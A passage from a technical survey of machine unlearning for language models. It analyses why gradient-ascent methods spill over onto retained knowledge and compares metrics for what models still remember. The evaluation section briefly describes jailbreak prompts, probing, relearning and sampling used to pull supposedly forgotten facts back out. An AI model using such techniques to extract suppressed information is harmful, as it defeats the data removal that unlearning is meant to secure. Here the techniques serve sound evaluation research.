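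This may explain why held-out retained data did not recover in Wang and colleagues' GradDiff run, but the theorem is about random labels rather than gradient ascent, so it does not prove this explanation.

Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to the training targets, because neither a random label nor "anything but the right answer" matches what a retrained model would output. They instead train a small network on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones and use its predictions as the targets for the deleted pictures. Accuracy was 53.4 per cent on the deleted couches, compared with 47.4 for the retrained model, and 97.4 per cent on the retained ones, also close to retraining. The procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining and 2 for gradient ascent. When the small network was trained on randomly chosen retained pictures, accuracy on the deleted couches dropped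 to 20.0 per cent, far below the retrained model's.

Language models show the same locality. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how far each retained example lay from the forget set in the model's internal representations. After unlearning, the model's outputs for closer examples overlapped less with its original outputs. They also ran plain gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B with RWKU, a benchmark for removing real-world knowledge that includes questions about neighboring facts. The score on the targeted facts fell by 8.5 points, from 76.9 to 68.4, and the score on the neighboring facts fell by nearly as much, 7.8 points, from 87.6 to 79.8.

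### Forget sets that resemble the rest of the data

If harm grows with similarity, a forget set drawn at random from the training data should be an especially bad case. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, start there. A retrained model has never trained on the forget examples, so for that model they are the same as fresh test data. Its accuracy on the two should therefore match, up to chance:

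$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{test}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{forget}}|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2\exp(-2|D_f|\epsilon^2)$$

With 400 randomly chosen forget examples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on test data by ten percentage points or more is below 0.07 per cent. A model that does well on test data but badly on a random forget set is therefore almost certainly unlike the retrained one.

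Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that lowering performance on a random forget set inevitably harms test performance. The inequality doesn't establish this, because it applies to a model trained without the forget set, whereas gradient ascent uses the forget set at every step. A flexible enough model could in principle fail only on the examples in the forget set.

The argument also has less force for arbitrary facts than for general skills. A model retrained without one of TOFU's invented authors cannot know what that author wrote, so low accuracy on such questions is correct. (The inequality also requires independent examples, and twenty questions about the same author are not independent.)

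The next case is a form of logistic regression simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose 1,000 training examples all carry the same information, so that the loss on each is $e^{-w}$ for a single weight $w$, and training adds a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2$ on large weights. To forget 100 of these examples, the model is then trained to minimize the average retain loss minus the average forget loss. Both averages equal $e^{-w}$, so they cancel and leave only the penalty. The penalty is smallest at $w=0$, where the model has learned nothing.

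With $\mu=0.1$, the original model has $w\approx1.75$. Removing 100 of 1,000 identical examples leaves the average loss unchanged, so the retrained model has exactly the same weight, and perfect unlearning would have required no change to the original model.

The general version allows many groups of examples, each with its own weight. Let group $j$ contain $R_j$ retained examples and $\alpha R_j$ forgotten ones. The solutions are

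$$w^{\text{original}}=W\!\left(\tfrac{(1+\alpha)R_j}{\mu|D|}\right),\quad w^{\text{retrained}}=W\!\left(\tfrac{R_j}{\mu|D_r|}\right),\quad w^{\text{ascent}}=W\!\left(\tfrac{R_j}{\mu|D_r|}\Big(1-\alpha\tfrac{|D_r|}{|D_f|}\Big)\right)$$

where $W(z)$ is the Lambert function, the solution of $We^{W}=z$. Consider a group whose share of the forget set is somewhat smaller than its share of the retain set. Retraining then raises the group's weight a little. If the group's forgotten examples are still numerous enough, the combination of descent and ascent lowers it. Every step is then in the wrong direction, and no stopping rule can help. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also solved a version numerically in which the forgotten and retained examples are only partly correlated, and found harm over a wide range of settings.

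Whether ascent is wrong from the first step depends on how the loss is averaged. These formulas average it over the remaining data, so each retained example counts for more after deletion. If one instead keeps dividing by the original 1,000, retraining in the example above lowers the weight from 1.75 to 1.68. Ascent then starts in the right direction but overshoots 1.68 and continues to zero, which early stopping could in principle prevent.

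Can fine-tuning on the retained data afterwards undo the harm? Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small counterexample with 14 points at four positions on a line, and a classifier with two parameters:

| Position | Label | Points | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | positive | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | positive | 4 | 2 |

The original model gets 13 of the 14 points right and misclassifies only the single point at position 3. A retrained model keeps the same boundary and gets 11 of the 12 retained points right. In the combined objective, the two forgotten points at position 4 exactly cancel the two retained ones there, so that position no longer affects where the best boundary falls. The best boundary now fits position 3 and misclassifies the retained points at position 4, so it gets only 10 of the 12 retained points right. This boundary is a local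 minimum of the original loss, and ordinary fine-tuning from there does not escape it. A different weight on the ascent term would remove the problem in this case, but the example can be adjusted so that the problem returns.

### Tests on image networks

Such small models can show only that a failure is possible, so Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on image networks, with and without descent on retained data. For each setting, they compared the distribution of margins on individual pictures between 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, most runs either barely changed the model or broke it.

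The result depended strongly on which pictures they removed. No run showed any sign of unlearning pictures that had a large influence on the model's other predictions. On an easier set of 0.2 per cent of the data, some runs that combined descent and ascent worked without breaking the model, but they needed about a quarter of the compute of retraining. With ten random pictures, some runs of plain ascent also appeared to succeed. Finding those runs meant choosing the learning rate and stopping point after seeing the comparison with retrained models, which a real operator would not have. They call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion".

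They also warn against drawing conclusions from MNIST. So many of its digits are near-duplicates that removing some of them hardly changes what a retrained model outputs, so a method can score well by doing almost nothing. This weakens the evidence from random deletions on MNIST, though not necessarily from deleting a whole digit class.

Correlation between the forgotten and retained examples is a plausible cause of the failures, and the greater difficulty with influential pictures supports this explanation. But the proofs cover only small models, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues leave open which correlations do the most harm. They suggest measuring this with a matrix of how much forgotten and retained examples influence one another.

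### How far GradDiff goes past the retrained model

Zhao and colleagues derive a matrix of this kind, along with an exact formula for how far a GradDiff model's outputs end up from the retrained model's in linear regression. They write GradDiff as minimizing the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss, so $\rho$ is the strength of the ascent. Both losses are sums divided by the total number of training examples $n$. On any set of inputs $a$, the gap is

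$$\text{gap}_a=\frac{\rho}{n}K_{af}\Big(I-\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\Big)^{-1}e_f$$

It is easiest to read from right to left. The vector $e_f$ holds the retrained model's errors on the forget set. If that model predicts the forgotten answers perfectly, the gap is zero. Otherwise the inverse in the middle amplifies the errors, and it amplifies them more when the matrix $K_{ff}$ is large, which happens when the retained data do little to determine the predictions on the forget set.

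The matrix $K_{af}$ then maps the result to the inputs $a$. For retained inputs, this matrix is $K_{rf}$, which measures how far a push on the forgotten outputs moves the retained ones. It uses the same overlaps between examples as Dolgova and Stich's result, but gives more weight to directions that the retained data constrain weakly.

Zhao and colleagues call $K_{ff}$ forget self-leverage and $K_{rf}$ retain cross-leverage. With one forgotten and one retained example, both are plain numbers. Suppose $K_{ff}/n=0.5$ and $K_{rf}/n=0.1$. The gaps, in multiples of the retrained model's error $e_f$, are then:

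| $\rho$ | Resulting model | Gap on the forgotten example | Gap on the retained example |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | original | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| 0 | retrained | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | GradDiff | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 1 | GradDiff | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.8 | GradDiff | 9 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | GradDiff | 19 | 3.8 |
| 2 or more | no minimum exists | – | – |

Setting $\rho=-1$ turns the subtraction into an addition, which gives ordinary training on all the data. GradDiff therefore follows the line from the original model to the retrained one and continues past it. In this example, any $\rho$ above 0.5 leaves the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning. Near the limit, even a small increase in $\rho$, from 1.8 to 1.9, doubles both gaps. The damage to the retained example is always a fifth of the overshoot on the forgotten one, so in this case any overshoot also damages the retained example.

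Many descriptions of GradDiff use averages over each set instead of these sums. If the two averages have equal weight, and leaving aside the regularization, $\rho$ equals the number of retained examples per forgotten one, which is 9 on the 10 per cent TOFU split and 99 on the 1 per cent split. Whether such values exceed the limit depends on $K_{ff}$, which is smaller when many retained examples resemble the forgotten ones.

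NPO fits the same formula once its fading weight is included. That weight shrinks the gap but does not generally remove it. When Zhao and colleagues deleted a digit class from MNIST, the model closest to a retrained one came from SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference to the original model. It came closest because the weights on its ascent steps had fallen to about 0.0001, so it had almost stopped ascending and was doing little besides training on the retained digits.

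Neural networks are not linear, so Zhao and colleagues approximated them as linear near the retrained model. They tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with weak ascent. For GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, the predicted gaps correlated with the actual gaps at 0.89 to 0.98 on forgotten examples and 0.72 to 0.97 on retained ones. The size of the gaps was harder to predict, with relative errors of 0.25 to 0.84.

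In these tests, however, the search for GradDiff's resting point began at the retrained model, which nobody has in practice. A check with one random seed started from the original model instead, as real unlearning does. GradDiff then reached a different resting point, and the correlation between predicted and actual gaps was about zero. The approximation does not cover plain gradient ascent, because nothing keeps it near the retrained model. The formula is therefore good evidence for why overshoot and spillover occur together, but it is weak evidence of how large either is in a real run.

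On TOFU, Zhao and colleagues used the two matrices to estimate leverage scores for Llama-3.2-1B before any unlearning, to predict which examples GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO would disturb. For retained examples, the rank correlation between the scores and the later gap between the unlearned and retrained models was 0.26 to 0.49, well above chance. That gap was 1.3 to 3.7 times as large for the quarter of examples with the highest scores as for the quarter with the lowest. For forgotten examples, the correlations were mostly 0.14 to 0.29, with no detectable correlation for NPO on the 1 per cent split.

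However, two simpler measures, an example's loss and the length of its gradient, each predicted the disturbance about as accurately, and both are available from the original model. The theory may have added so little partly because its estimates used only 5.6 million adapter parameters to represent a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

### Common words and the prompt

How forgetting spreads depends on the words within an answer as well as the similarity between whole examples. If the forget set contains "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the last word reveals the fact, but plain gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in the sentence.

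Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, blame this for the collapse of unlearned models. They measured how much each token of a prompt contributes to the answer by deleting it and recording the change in the answer's average log-probability:

$$C(x_i,y)=\mathrm{LP}(x,y)-\mathrm{LP}(x\setminus\{x_i\},y)$$

In successful unlearning, the model stopped relying on the words that had led to the right answer. On news questions, it relied on largely the same words as before in 69.6 per cent of cases where it kept the answer, but in only 35.4 per cent of cases where it lost the answer. In a collapsed model, no word of the prompt affected the output, which was nonsense whatever the question. The proposed explanation is that the loss had penalized words like "when", "did" and "get" along with the names and facts.

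The evidence for the collapsed case is an illustrative example, with no count of how often it happens. The example also doesn't show what caused the collapse, because a model that emits the same string for every prompt will show no effect from deleting a word, whatever the cause. Xu and colleagues found that unlearning changed the predicted probabilities much more at the tokens that carried the fact than at ordinary ones. That fits the early stage of ascent, when very predictable words receive only a small push, but not uniform damage to all words. Damage to common words may therefore matter more late in a run.

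### Does it help to target only the secret words?

Forgetting can spread even when the forgetting loss is applied only to the words that carry the unwanted information. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, used GPT-4 to mark those words in TOFU's answers and then ran NPO on the 5 per cent split. Ordinary NPO reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. NPO restricted to the marked words did better but still lost 74 per cent of the utility. The loss on the unmarked words also rose, although nothing in the objective pushed it up.

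We would expect this because the parameters are shared. Selecting tokens removes some of the damaging terms, but the remaining ones still act on the same weights. Questions about two authors' birthplaces look much alike, so an update that suppresses one author's city is likely to disturb both answers.

Zhou and colleagues made two further changes. They trained the model on the unmarked words of the forget answers, so that it would keep them. They also replaced NPO's loss with one that lowers the logits of the marked words directly:

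$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\sum_{i}\big(z_i^{\mathrm{ref}}-z_i\big)\right)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the set of marked words, $z_i$ is the logit of a marked word, $z_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its value in the original model, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. They argue that a model can make a word less probable by raising the logits of all the other words, which distorts predictions unrelated to the secret. Raising those logits does not reduce a loss on the word's own logit. The full method kept 70 per cent of utility on the 10 per cent TOFU split and had the best forget quality of the methods they compared.

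The gains were less clear when Zhou and colleagues tested the method on longer texts, in MUSE's two tasks of forgetting news articles and the Harry Potter books. These texts were too long for GPT-4, so a smaller model marked the words. A word counted as general if the model could guess it from the context when it was hidden. Without training on retained data, the full method reduced the score for retained knowledge to zero on both tasks, as plain ascent did.

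With a retain term, the score on the news task was 43.7, compared with 54.6 before unlearning, 5.9 for GradDiff and 45.8 for SimNPO. But the model had also forgotten less. It scored 54.7 on questions about the articles it was meant to forget, compared with 63.7 before unlearning and 31.7 for a retrained model. Part of the preserved knowledge may therefore reflect weaker unlearning.

Xu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they added their changes one at a time. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for them. RULE, an existing method of this type, gives one reward to a whole answer. Xu and colleagues instead penalize the individual tokens that name the fact to be forgotten and reward words of refusal. They do the reverse for retained questions. They also flatten the model's predictions at the tokens that name the fact,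 and sample retained examples close to the forget set more often during training.

The tests of each stage used Llama-3-8B and the RWKU benchmark, with two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. A lower score on targeted facts means more forgetting, and a higher score on neighboring facts means less of the forgetting spread to them.

| Method | Targeted facts, PPO | Neighboring facts, PPO | Targeted facts, GRPO | Neighboring facts, GRPO |
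|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Whole-answer reward | 30.3 | 61.4 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| With token-level reward | 27.7 | 63.9 | 25.6 | 70.4 |
| With flattened predictions | 24.0 | 61.6 | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| With more training on near neighbors | 23.7 | 67.7 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Token-level rewards improved forgetting but changed retention by only a few points, up in one case and down in the other. Training more on the examples most similar to the forget set gave the clearest gain in retention, about six points with either algorithm. Common words therefore seem to account for only part of the spillover. Much of the rest comes from the overlap between one fact and its neighbors, which remains even when the loss is applied to exactly the right word. With all three changes, the model still scored 16 to 20 points lower on neighboring facts than before unlearning.

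## Measuring what a model still remembers

An unlearned model can appear to have forgotten under one score but not under another. Some scores use the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer. Others compare the text it writes with that answer, or measure how much help the model needs to reproduce the answer.

### The common scores

Suppose the correct answer to a TOFU question is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction", and each of its ten words is one token. After unlearning, the model has forgotten her genre but still produces the rest of the sentence, with "romance" in place of "historical fiction".

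Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. It is 2 if every correct token has a probability of 0.5, and it rises without limit as the answer becomes less likely. It is sensitive to small changes in these probabilities, but it does not show which tokens changed. An answer with nine tokens at a probability of 0.9 and one at one in a million has a perplexity of about 4.4, the same as an answer with every token at 0.23, although only the first looks like the removal of a single fact.

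ROUGE-L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the correct answer and the model's answer, divided by the length of the correct answer. The "romance" answer shares eight of the correct answer's ten words, so it scores 0.8 even though it gets the fact wrong. The reply "historical fiction" is correct but scores 0.2 because it contains only two of those words.

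Exact memorization is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first when given the question and the correct tokens before each one. The example model would miss "historical" but probably continue with "fiction" once given that word, for a score of 0.9.

The KL divergence between the original and unlearned models' predictions, used earlier as a training penalty, can also serve as a score. A high value can mean either thorough forgetting or a ruined model.

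The truth ratio compares a paraphrase of the correct answer with a false answer of similar structure. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a common software framework for unlearning tests, define it as

$$\frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct})+p(\text{false})}$$

so that a higher value means more knowledge. They describe the original TOFU version as the smaller of the two possible ratios between these probabilities. That version is 1 when the model is indifferent, and equally low whether the model strongly prefers the correct answer or the false one.

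TOFU's model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores: probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. A single low score can pull this mean down. If eight of the scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 but the harmonic mean is 0.08. A collapse in utility therefore doesn't necessarily mean that all nine scores collapsed.

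### Extraction strength

Extraction strength measures how much of the answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Wang and colleagues took the idea from work by Carlini and colleagues in 2021 on extracting training data. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, write it for an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$ as

$$1-\frac{k^*}{T},\qquad k^*=\min\{k: M(q\oplus a_{1:k})=a_{k+1:T}\}$$

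Here $\oplus$ joins two texts, and $M$ is the model's output under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Suppose a model needs the question and at least the first four tokens of a ten-token answer to reproduce the other six exactly. Then $k^*=4$ and the score is $1-4/10=0.6$. A score of 1 means the model can reproduce the whole answer from the question alone.

Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so the model completes the answer correctly from a given point only if it ranks every remaining correct token first. Extraction strength is therefore the number of consecutive correct predictions at the end of the answer, divided by the answer's length. Exact memorization is the fraction of correct predictions in the whole answer, so it is never lower than extraction strength.

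| Positions where a ten-token prediction fails | Exact memorization | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 only | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 9 only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 only | 0.9 | 0 |

The "romance" model in the fourth row has an extraction strength of 0.1, which reflects the loss of the fact much better than its ROUGE-L of 0.8. But this depends on the fact coming late in the sentence. If the correct answer were "Historical fiction is the genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in", a model that failed only on the first word would have an extraction strength of 0.9, because it could predict most of the rest from the question and ordinary grammar.

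### Exact, paraphrased and similar

The 2024 version of Wang and colleagues' paper used three such scores, called "parameterization strength". Each is based on the shortest prefix that leads the model to produce a matching continuation, and they differ in the question or in how closely the continuation must match.

| Score | Requirement | Desired on the forget set | Desired on retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
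| Exact | The model completes the original text word for word | Low | High |
| Paraphrased | The same, after a reworded question | Low | High |
| Similar | The continuation has a ROUGE-L of at least 0.5 | High | High |

Low exact and paraphrased scores on retained data show that the model has lost knowledge. On the forget set, the paraphrased score checks for shallow forgetting, in which the model has lost only the link between one wording of a question and its answer. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple rewording raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

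The similar score was meant to catch broken output such as the repeated "Kuwait" in the Phi-1.5 run, which shares nothing with the correct answer. The earlier reply in that run was a fluent sentence with the wrong book title, and it kept the first nine words of the correct 17-word answer. Its word overlap is 9/17, or 0.53, so it passes the 0.5 threshold when the prompt contains the question and none of the answer.

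A high similar score on the forget set is a good sign only if the exact score is low, since a model that has forgotten nothing also gets a high similar score. The 2024 paper's definitions treat a high similar score on the forget set as desirable, but its instructions for the final assessment list a low one as a sign of effective forgetting. This may be an error, with "similar" written in place of "paraphrased".

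Wang and colleagues revised the paper in February 2025. They adopted the name "extraction strength" and kept only the exact and paraphrased scores, so the revised evaluation has no separate check for gibberish in answers about forgotten material. Dorna and colleagues include such a check in their framework, using a classifier that predicts whether a text is gibberish.

The formula also changed from counting the prefix over the whole string, including the question, in the 2024 version to counting it over the answer alone in the 2025 version. Before any unlearning, the exact score of Phi-1.5 on retained data was 0.668 in the first version and 0.443 in the second, so figures from the two shouldn't be compared directly.

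The paraphrased score also starts so low on small models that it has little room to show forgetting. For Phi-1.5 in the 2025 version, it was only 0.16 to 0.24 on the forget sets before unlearning, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for the exact score.

### Choosing by correlation

In the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues also tested whether extraction strength was the right choice by comparing it with perplexity, ROUGE-L, exact memorization and KL divergence. They left out scores that need a retrained model and task-specific scores, such as multiple-choice accuracy or grading by GPT.

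They reasoned that a good score should reflect the knowledge stored in the model rather than surface behavior that a trick can change. They unlearned two models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, on three forget fractions with four methods: gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and training to reply "I don't know". This gives 24 combinations. They then scored the models before and after each of four interventions:

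- **Jailbreaking.** One prompt orders the model not to apologize and to answer the question. Another makes it begin by declaring that it knows the answer. The results are averaged.
- **Probing.** A linear decoder turns the activations of a middle or late layer into predictions of words. Wang and colleagues trained one for each of three layers, for five passes through the whole TOFU dataset.
- **Relearning.** The model trains on the forget set again for one pass.
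- **Token noise.** The model stays the same, but random tokens replace 5 per cent of the tokens in each text (at least one), and the damaged text becomes the standard for scoring.

Wang and colleagues allowed scores to rise or fall after an intervention, but required the scores before and after to have a linear relationship, which would preserve the ranking of the models. They measured this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The first number in each cell below is for the forget set and the second is for retained data.

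| Score | Jailbreaking | Probing | Relearning | Token noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.73 / −0.01 | 0.70 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| KL divergence | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.72 / −0.01 | 0.68 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.54 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.97 / 0.89 |
| Exact memorization | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Extraction strength | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.96 / 0.97 |

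Wang and colleagues chose extraction strength as the most robust metric overall. The results show that ROUGE-L is clearly less robust on the forget set, as are perplexity and KL divergence after probing, but they don't clearly separate extraction strength from exact memorization. After probing, extraction strength scores 0.01 higher than exact memorization on the forget set and 0.09 lower on retained data. Its lead is most consistent on relearning, but is uncertain there too. If each combination contributed one model, the usual 95 per cent interval around its correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.50 to 0.89, which includes exact memorization's 0.65.

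### The causal assumption

The test depends on a causal assumption that Wang and colleagues set out in an appendix. They assume that stored knowledge affects both the score and the model's behavior, and that an intervention changes only superficial behavior, not the knowledge. If so, a score that ranks the models differently after the intervention must be affected by superficial behavior.

Relearning violates this assumption because training on the forget set restores knowledge. Two models with the same score before relearning may learn the answers at different speeds, and even a perfectly accurate score would then differ between them. The low correlations in that column could therefore come from real changes in the models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relearning and token noise are less suitable than jailbreaking and probing, and recommend concentrating on the latter two. On those,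 exact memorization does about as well as extraction strength.

Probing may break the assumption as well. The decoder is trained on all of TOFU, including the answers that the model was supposed to forget, so it may learn some of them itself. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises a similar objection to many unlearning tests, which add new information to the model and so make it hard to tell what the model already knew from what the test introduced. Dorna and colleagues also tried probing in their own setup, but left it out of their main comparison because the probed models did so badly on every score that no clear trend appeared.

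Token noise has a different problem, in that it changes what counts as correct without changing the model's knowledge. If one token of a perfectly memorized 20-token answer is replaced at random, the model cannot predict the new token, so the tester must supply everything up to and including it. Averaged over the 20 possible positions, extraction strength falls from 1 to 0.475 at best. Yet the correlation for the forget set was 0.96 across the models.

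More generally, a correlation is unaffected if an intervention halves every score or adds the same amount to each. If a jailbreak raised three models' scores from 0, 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the correlation would be perfect, even though the first model had seemed to retain nothing and now completes almost a third of the answer. A high correlation therefore supports using the score to rank models, but not treating a score near zero as proof that the knowledge is gone.

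### A test with known answers

Dorna and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by building models whose knowledge they controlled. They compared 12 scores using Llama-3.2-1B and the 10 per cent TOFU split, which has 400 forget examples. They trained 30 models on the facts in the forget set, presented in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and another 30 on similar material without those facts.

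A good score should be higher for models with the knowledge than for models without it. Dorna and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. ROUGE reached 0.79, so it ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. One likely reason is that TOFU's answers are long, so a model can match much of the sentence without getting the fact right, as in the "romance" example.

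The AUC shows whether a score can detect knowledge that a model learned in the ordinary way, but not whether it can detect knowledge that unlearning has merely hidden, because neither group contains unlearned models. Dorna and colleagues therefore ran two further tests on a pool of about 400 models unlearned with eight methods. They excluded models that had lost more than 20 per cent of their utility. For each score, they also excluded models that the score did not classify as unlearned.

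The first test was quantization, which stores the model's parameters less precisely, here in 4 bits each. It adds no information about the forget set, so a score that rises afterwards had probably missed something. The result is the score before quantization divided by the score after, with a maximum of 1. (The paper's text labels the two values the other way round, which would reward a score for rising.)

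The second test was relearning, but with a comparison that Wang and colleagues lacked. Dorna and colleagues trained both the unlearned model and a retrained one on the forget set, then divided the retrained model's gain by the unlearned model's, again capping the result at 1. If the retrained model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, the result is 0.5. Both models receive the same new information, so the unlearned model's larger gain suggests that it had kept some of the old knowledge.

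The overall figure is a harmonic mean of the AUC and the combined result of the two tests.

| Score | AUC | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE on paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
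| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Four membership inference scores | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.40–0.59 | 0.61–0.71 |

Membership inference scores use the model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. Three of the four scores separated the two groups well, but all four did poorly on quantization.

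Extraction strength ranked first, as it had for Wang and colleagues, but this result is better evidence because the first test has known answers. The truth ratio was best at telling the two groups apart. Extraction strength ranked above it because of the relearning test, which also accounts for most of its lead over exact memorization. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much weight one gives to relearning. The exclusion rule adds some uncertainty, since each score was tested on a somewhat different set of unlearned models. Dorna and colleagues also caution that their results come from a narrow setup and need to be extended to other unlearning tasks and methods.

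### When a low score is misleading

Yüce and colleagues point out that extraction strength fails when a model reproduces an entire answer except for the last token. However much of the correct answer the tester supplies, greedy decoding still ends in the same wrong token. The model therefore never completes the answer exactly and scores 0, the same as a model that gets every token wrong. Even a change in punctuation or capitalization at the end can cause this, though it has no bearing on whether the model remembers the fact.

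Yüce and colleagues conclude that a low score "does not certify forgetting", and pair extraction strength with grading by another language model, GPT-5.4-mini. The judge sees the question, the correct answer and the unlearned model's reply, and grades the reply from 0 to 1. For the forget set, they ask several paraphrases of each question, first alone and then preceded by some retained question-and-answer pairs, which might jog the model's memory. They keep the highest grade:

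$$J_{\text{worst}}=\max_i\,\max\big(J(\hat a^{(i)}),\,J(\tilde a^{(i)})\big)$$

where $\hat a^{(i)}$ is the reply to the $i$-th paraphrase alone and $\tilde a^{(i)}$ is the reply with the extra examples. One successful attempt is enough to show that the model can still produce the fact. For retained data they average the grades over the paraphrases instead, because a reworded question can lead to a differently worded answer that is just as good.

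The two kinds of measurement can disagree sharply. On the 10 per cent TOFU split with Llama-3.2-1B, Yüce and colleagues compared their own method, which learns which words carry the unwanted facts, with one that targets nouns. The two methods produced nearly the same gap between extraction strength on retained and forgotten data, at 0.717 and 0.712. The judge's worst-case grade on the forget set, however, fell by 84.4 per cent with their method and 40.9 per cent with the other. Subtracting the percentage loss on retained data left 78.1 and 35.4.

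This was the most extreme case. The eight methods in that comparison ranked in broadly similar order by extraction strength on the forget set and by the judge, with a rank correlation of about 0.71. The absolute levels are more worrying, because another method cut extraction strength on the forget set from 0.706 to 0.062, a drop of 91 per cent, while its worst-case grade fell by only half. Yüce and colleagues had also used the extraction gap to tune every method, and tuning to a score tends to favor models with flaws that the score misses.

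The exact-match rule can't explain all of the disagreement. The judge's test also uses paraphrased questions, adds examples and keeps the worst result, so it would find more surviving knowledge even if its grading were equally strict. The judge can also make mistakes. Yüce and colleagues checked its grades against human annotations, but they warn that the grades may depend on which model does the judging, and their final evaluations are single runs.

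A judge can recognize a reworded fact, but only if the model produces it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* addresses facts that can still be inferred from related facts the model retains. Its evaluation gives the judge a graph of those related facts, with the model's confidence in each, and the judge reasons over the graph to decide whether unlearning succeeded.

Greedy decoding can hide a fact more directly. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues found in *Leak@k* that almost all existing unlearning methods can look successful under greedy decoding, while sensitive information reliably returns when the model samples its answers at random. Extraction strength, exact memorization and the judge's test in *Learning What to Forget* all depend on the model's most likely token at each position. Suppose "romance" has a probability of 0.4 at the crucial point and "historical" has 0.3. Greedy decoding never produces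 "historical" there, however often the tester asks. Ordinary sampling has a 97 per cent chance of producing it at least once in ten attempts.

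## What gradient ascent did to the models it was tested on

The claim that gradient ascent removes far too much comes from experiments Wang and colleagues ran in 2024 on two fairly small models. Plain gradient ascent left both models unable to reproduce any of the tested text, including the text they were meant to keep. Later tests on newer models often had the same result, but runs that stopped early or aimed for less forgetting did less damage.

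### The 2024 runs

Wang and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B on all of TOFU's invented authors. They then ran plain ascent, GradDiff and the KL variant for five passes through a forget set of 1, 5 or 10 per cent, raising the step size to its full value over the first pass. They tested retention on the 400 held-out pairs, which represent the data that the developer of a real model could never check in full. The scores below use the 2024 form of extraction strength, in which higher values mean more word-for-word recall.

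The GradDiff run on Phi-1.5 with the 10 per cent split, in which the forget loss reached 88.8, lasted 250 steps. Nearly all the damage came between steps 25 and 50, and Llama-2-7B followed the same course:

| Step | Phi-1.5, held-out | Phi-1.5, forget set | Llama-2-7B, held-out | Llama-2-7B, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.668 | 0.649 | 0.914 | 0.779 |
| 25 | 0.658 | 0.526 | 0.813 | 0.670 |
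| 50 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.077 | 0.027 |
| 75 | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 150 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 250 | 0.164 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Phi-1.5 eventually regained about a quarter of its original score on held-out data, while Llama-2-7B regained nothing. Plain ascent cut held-out scores even faster, to 0.120 for Phi-1.5 by step 25 and to zero for both models by step 50.

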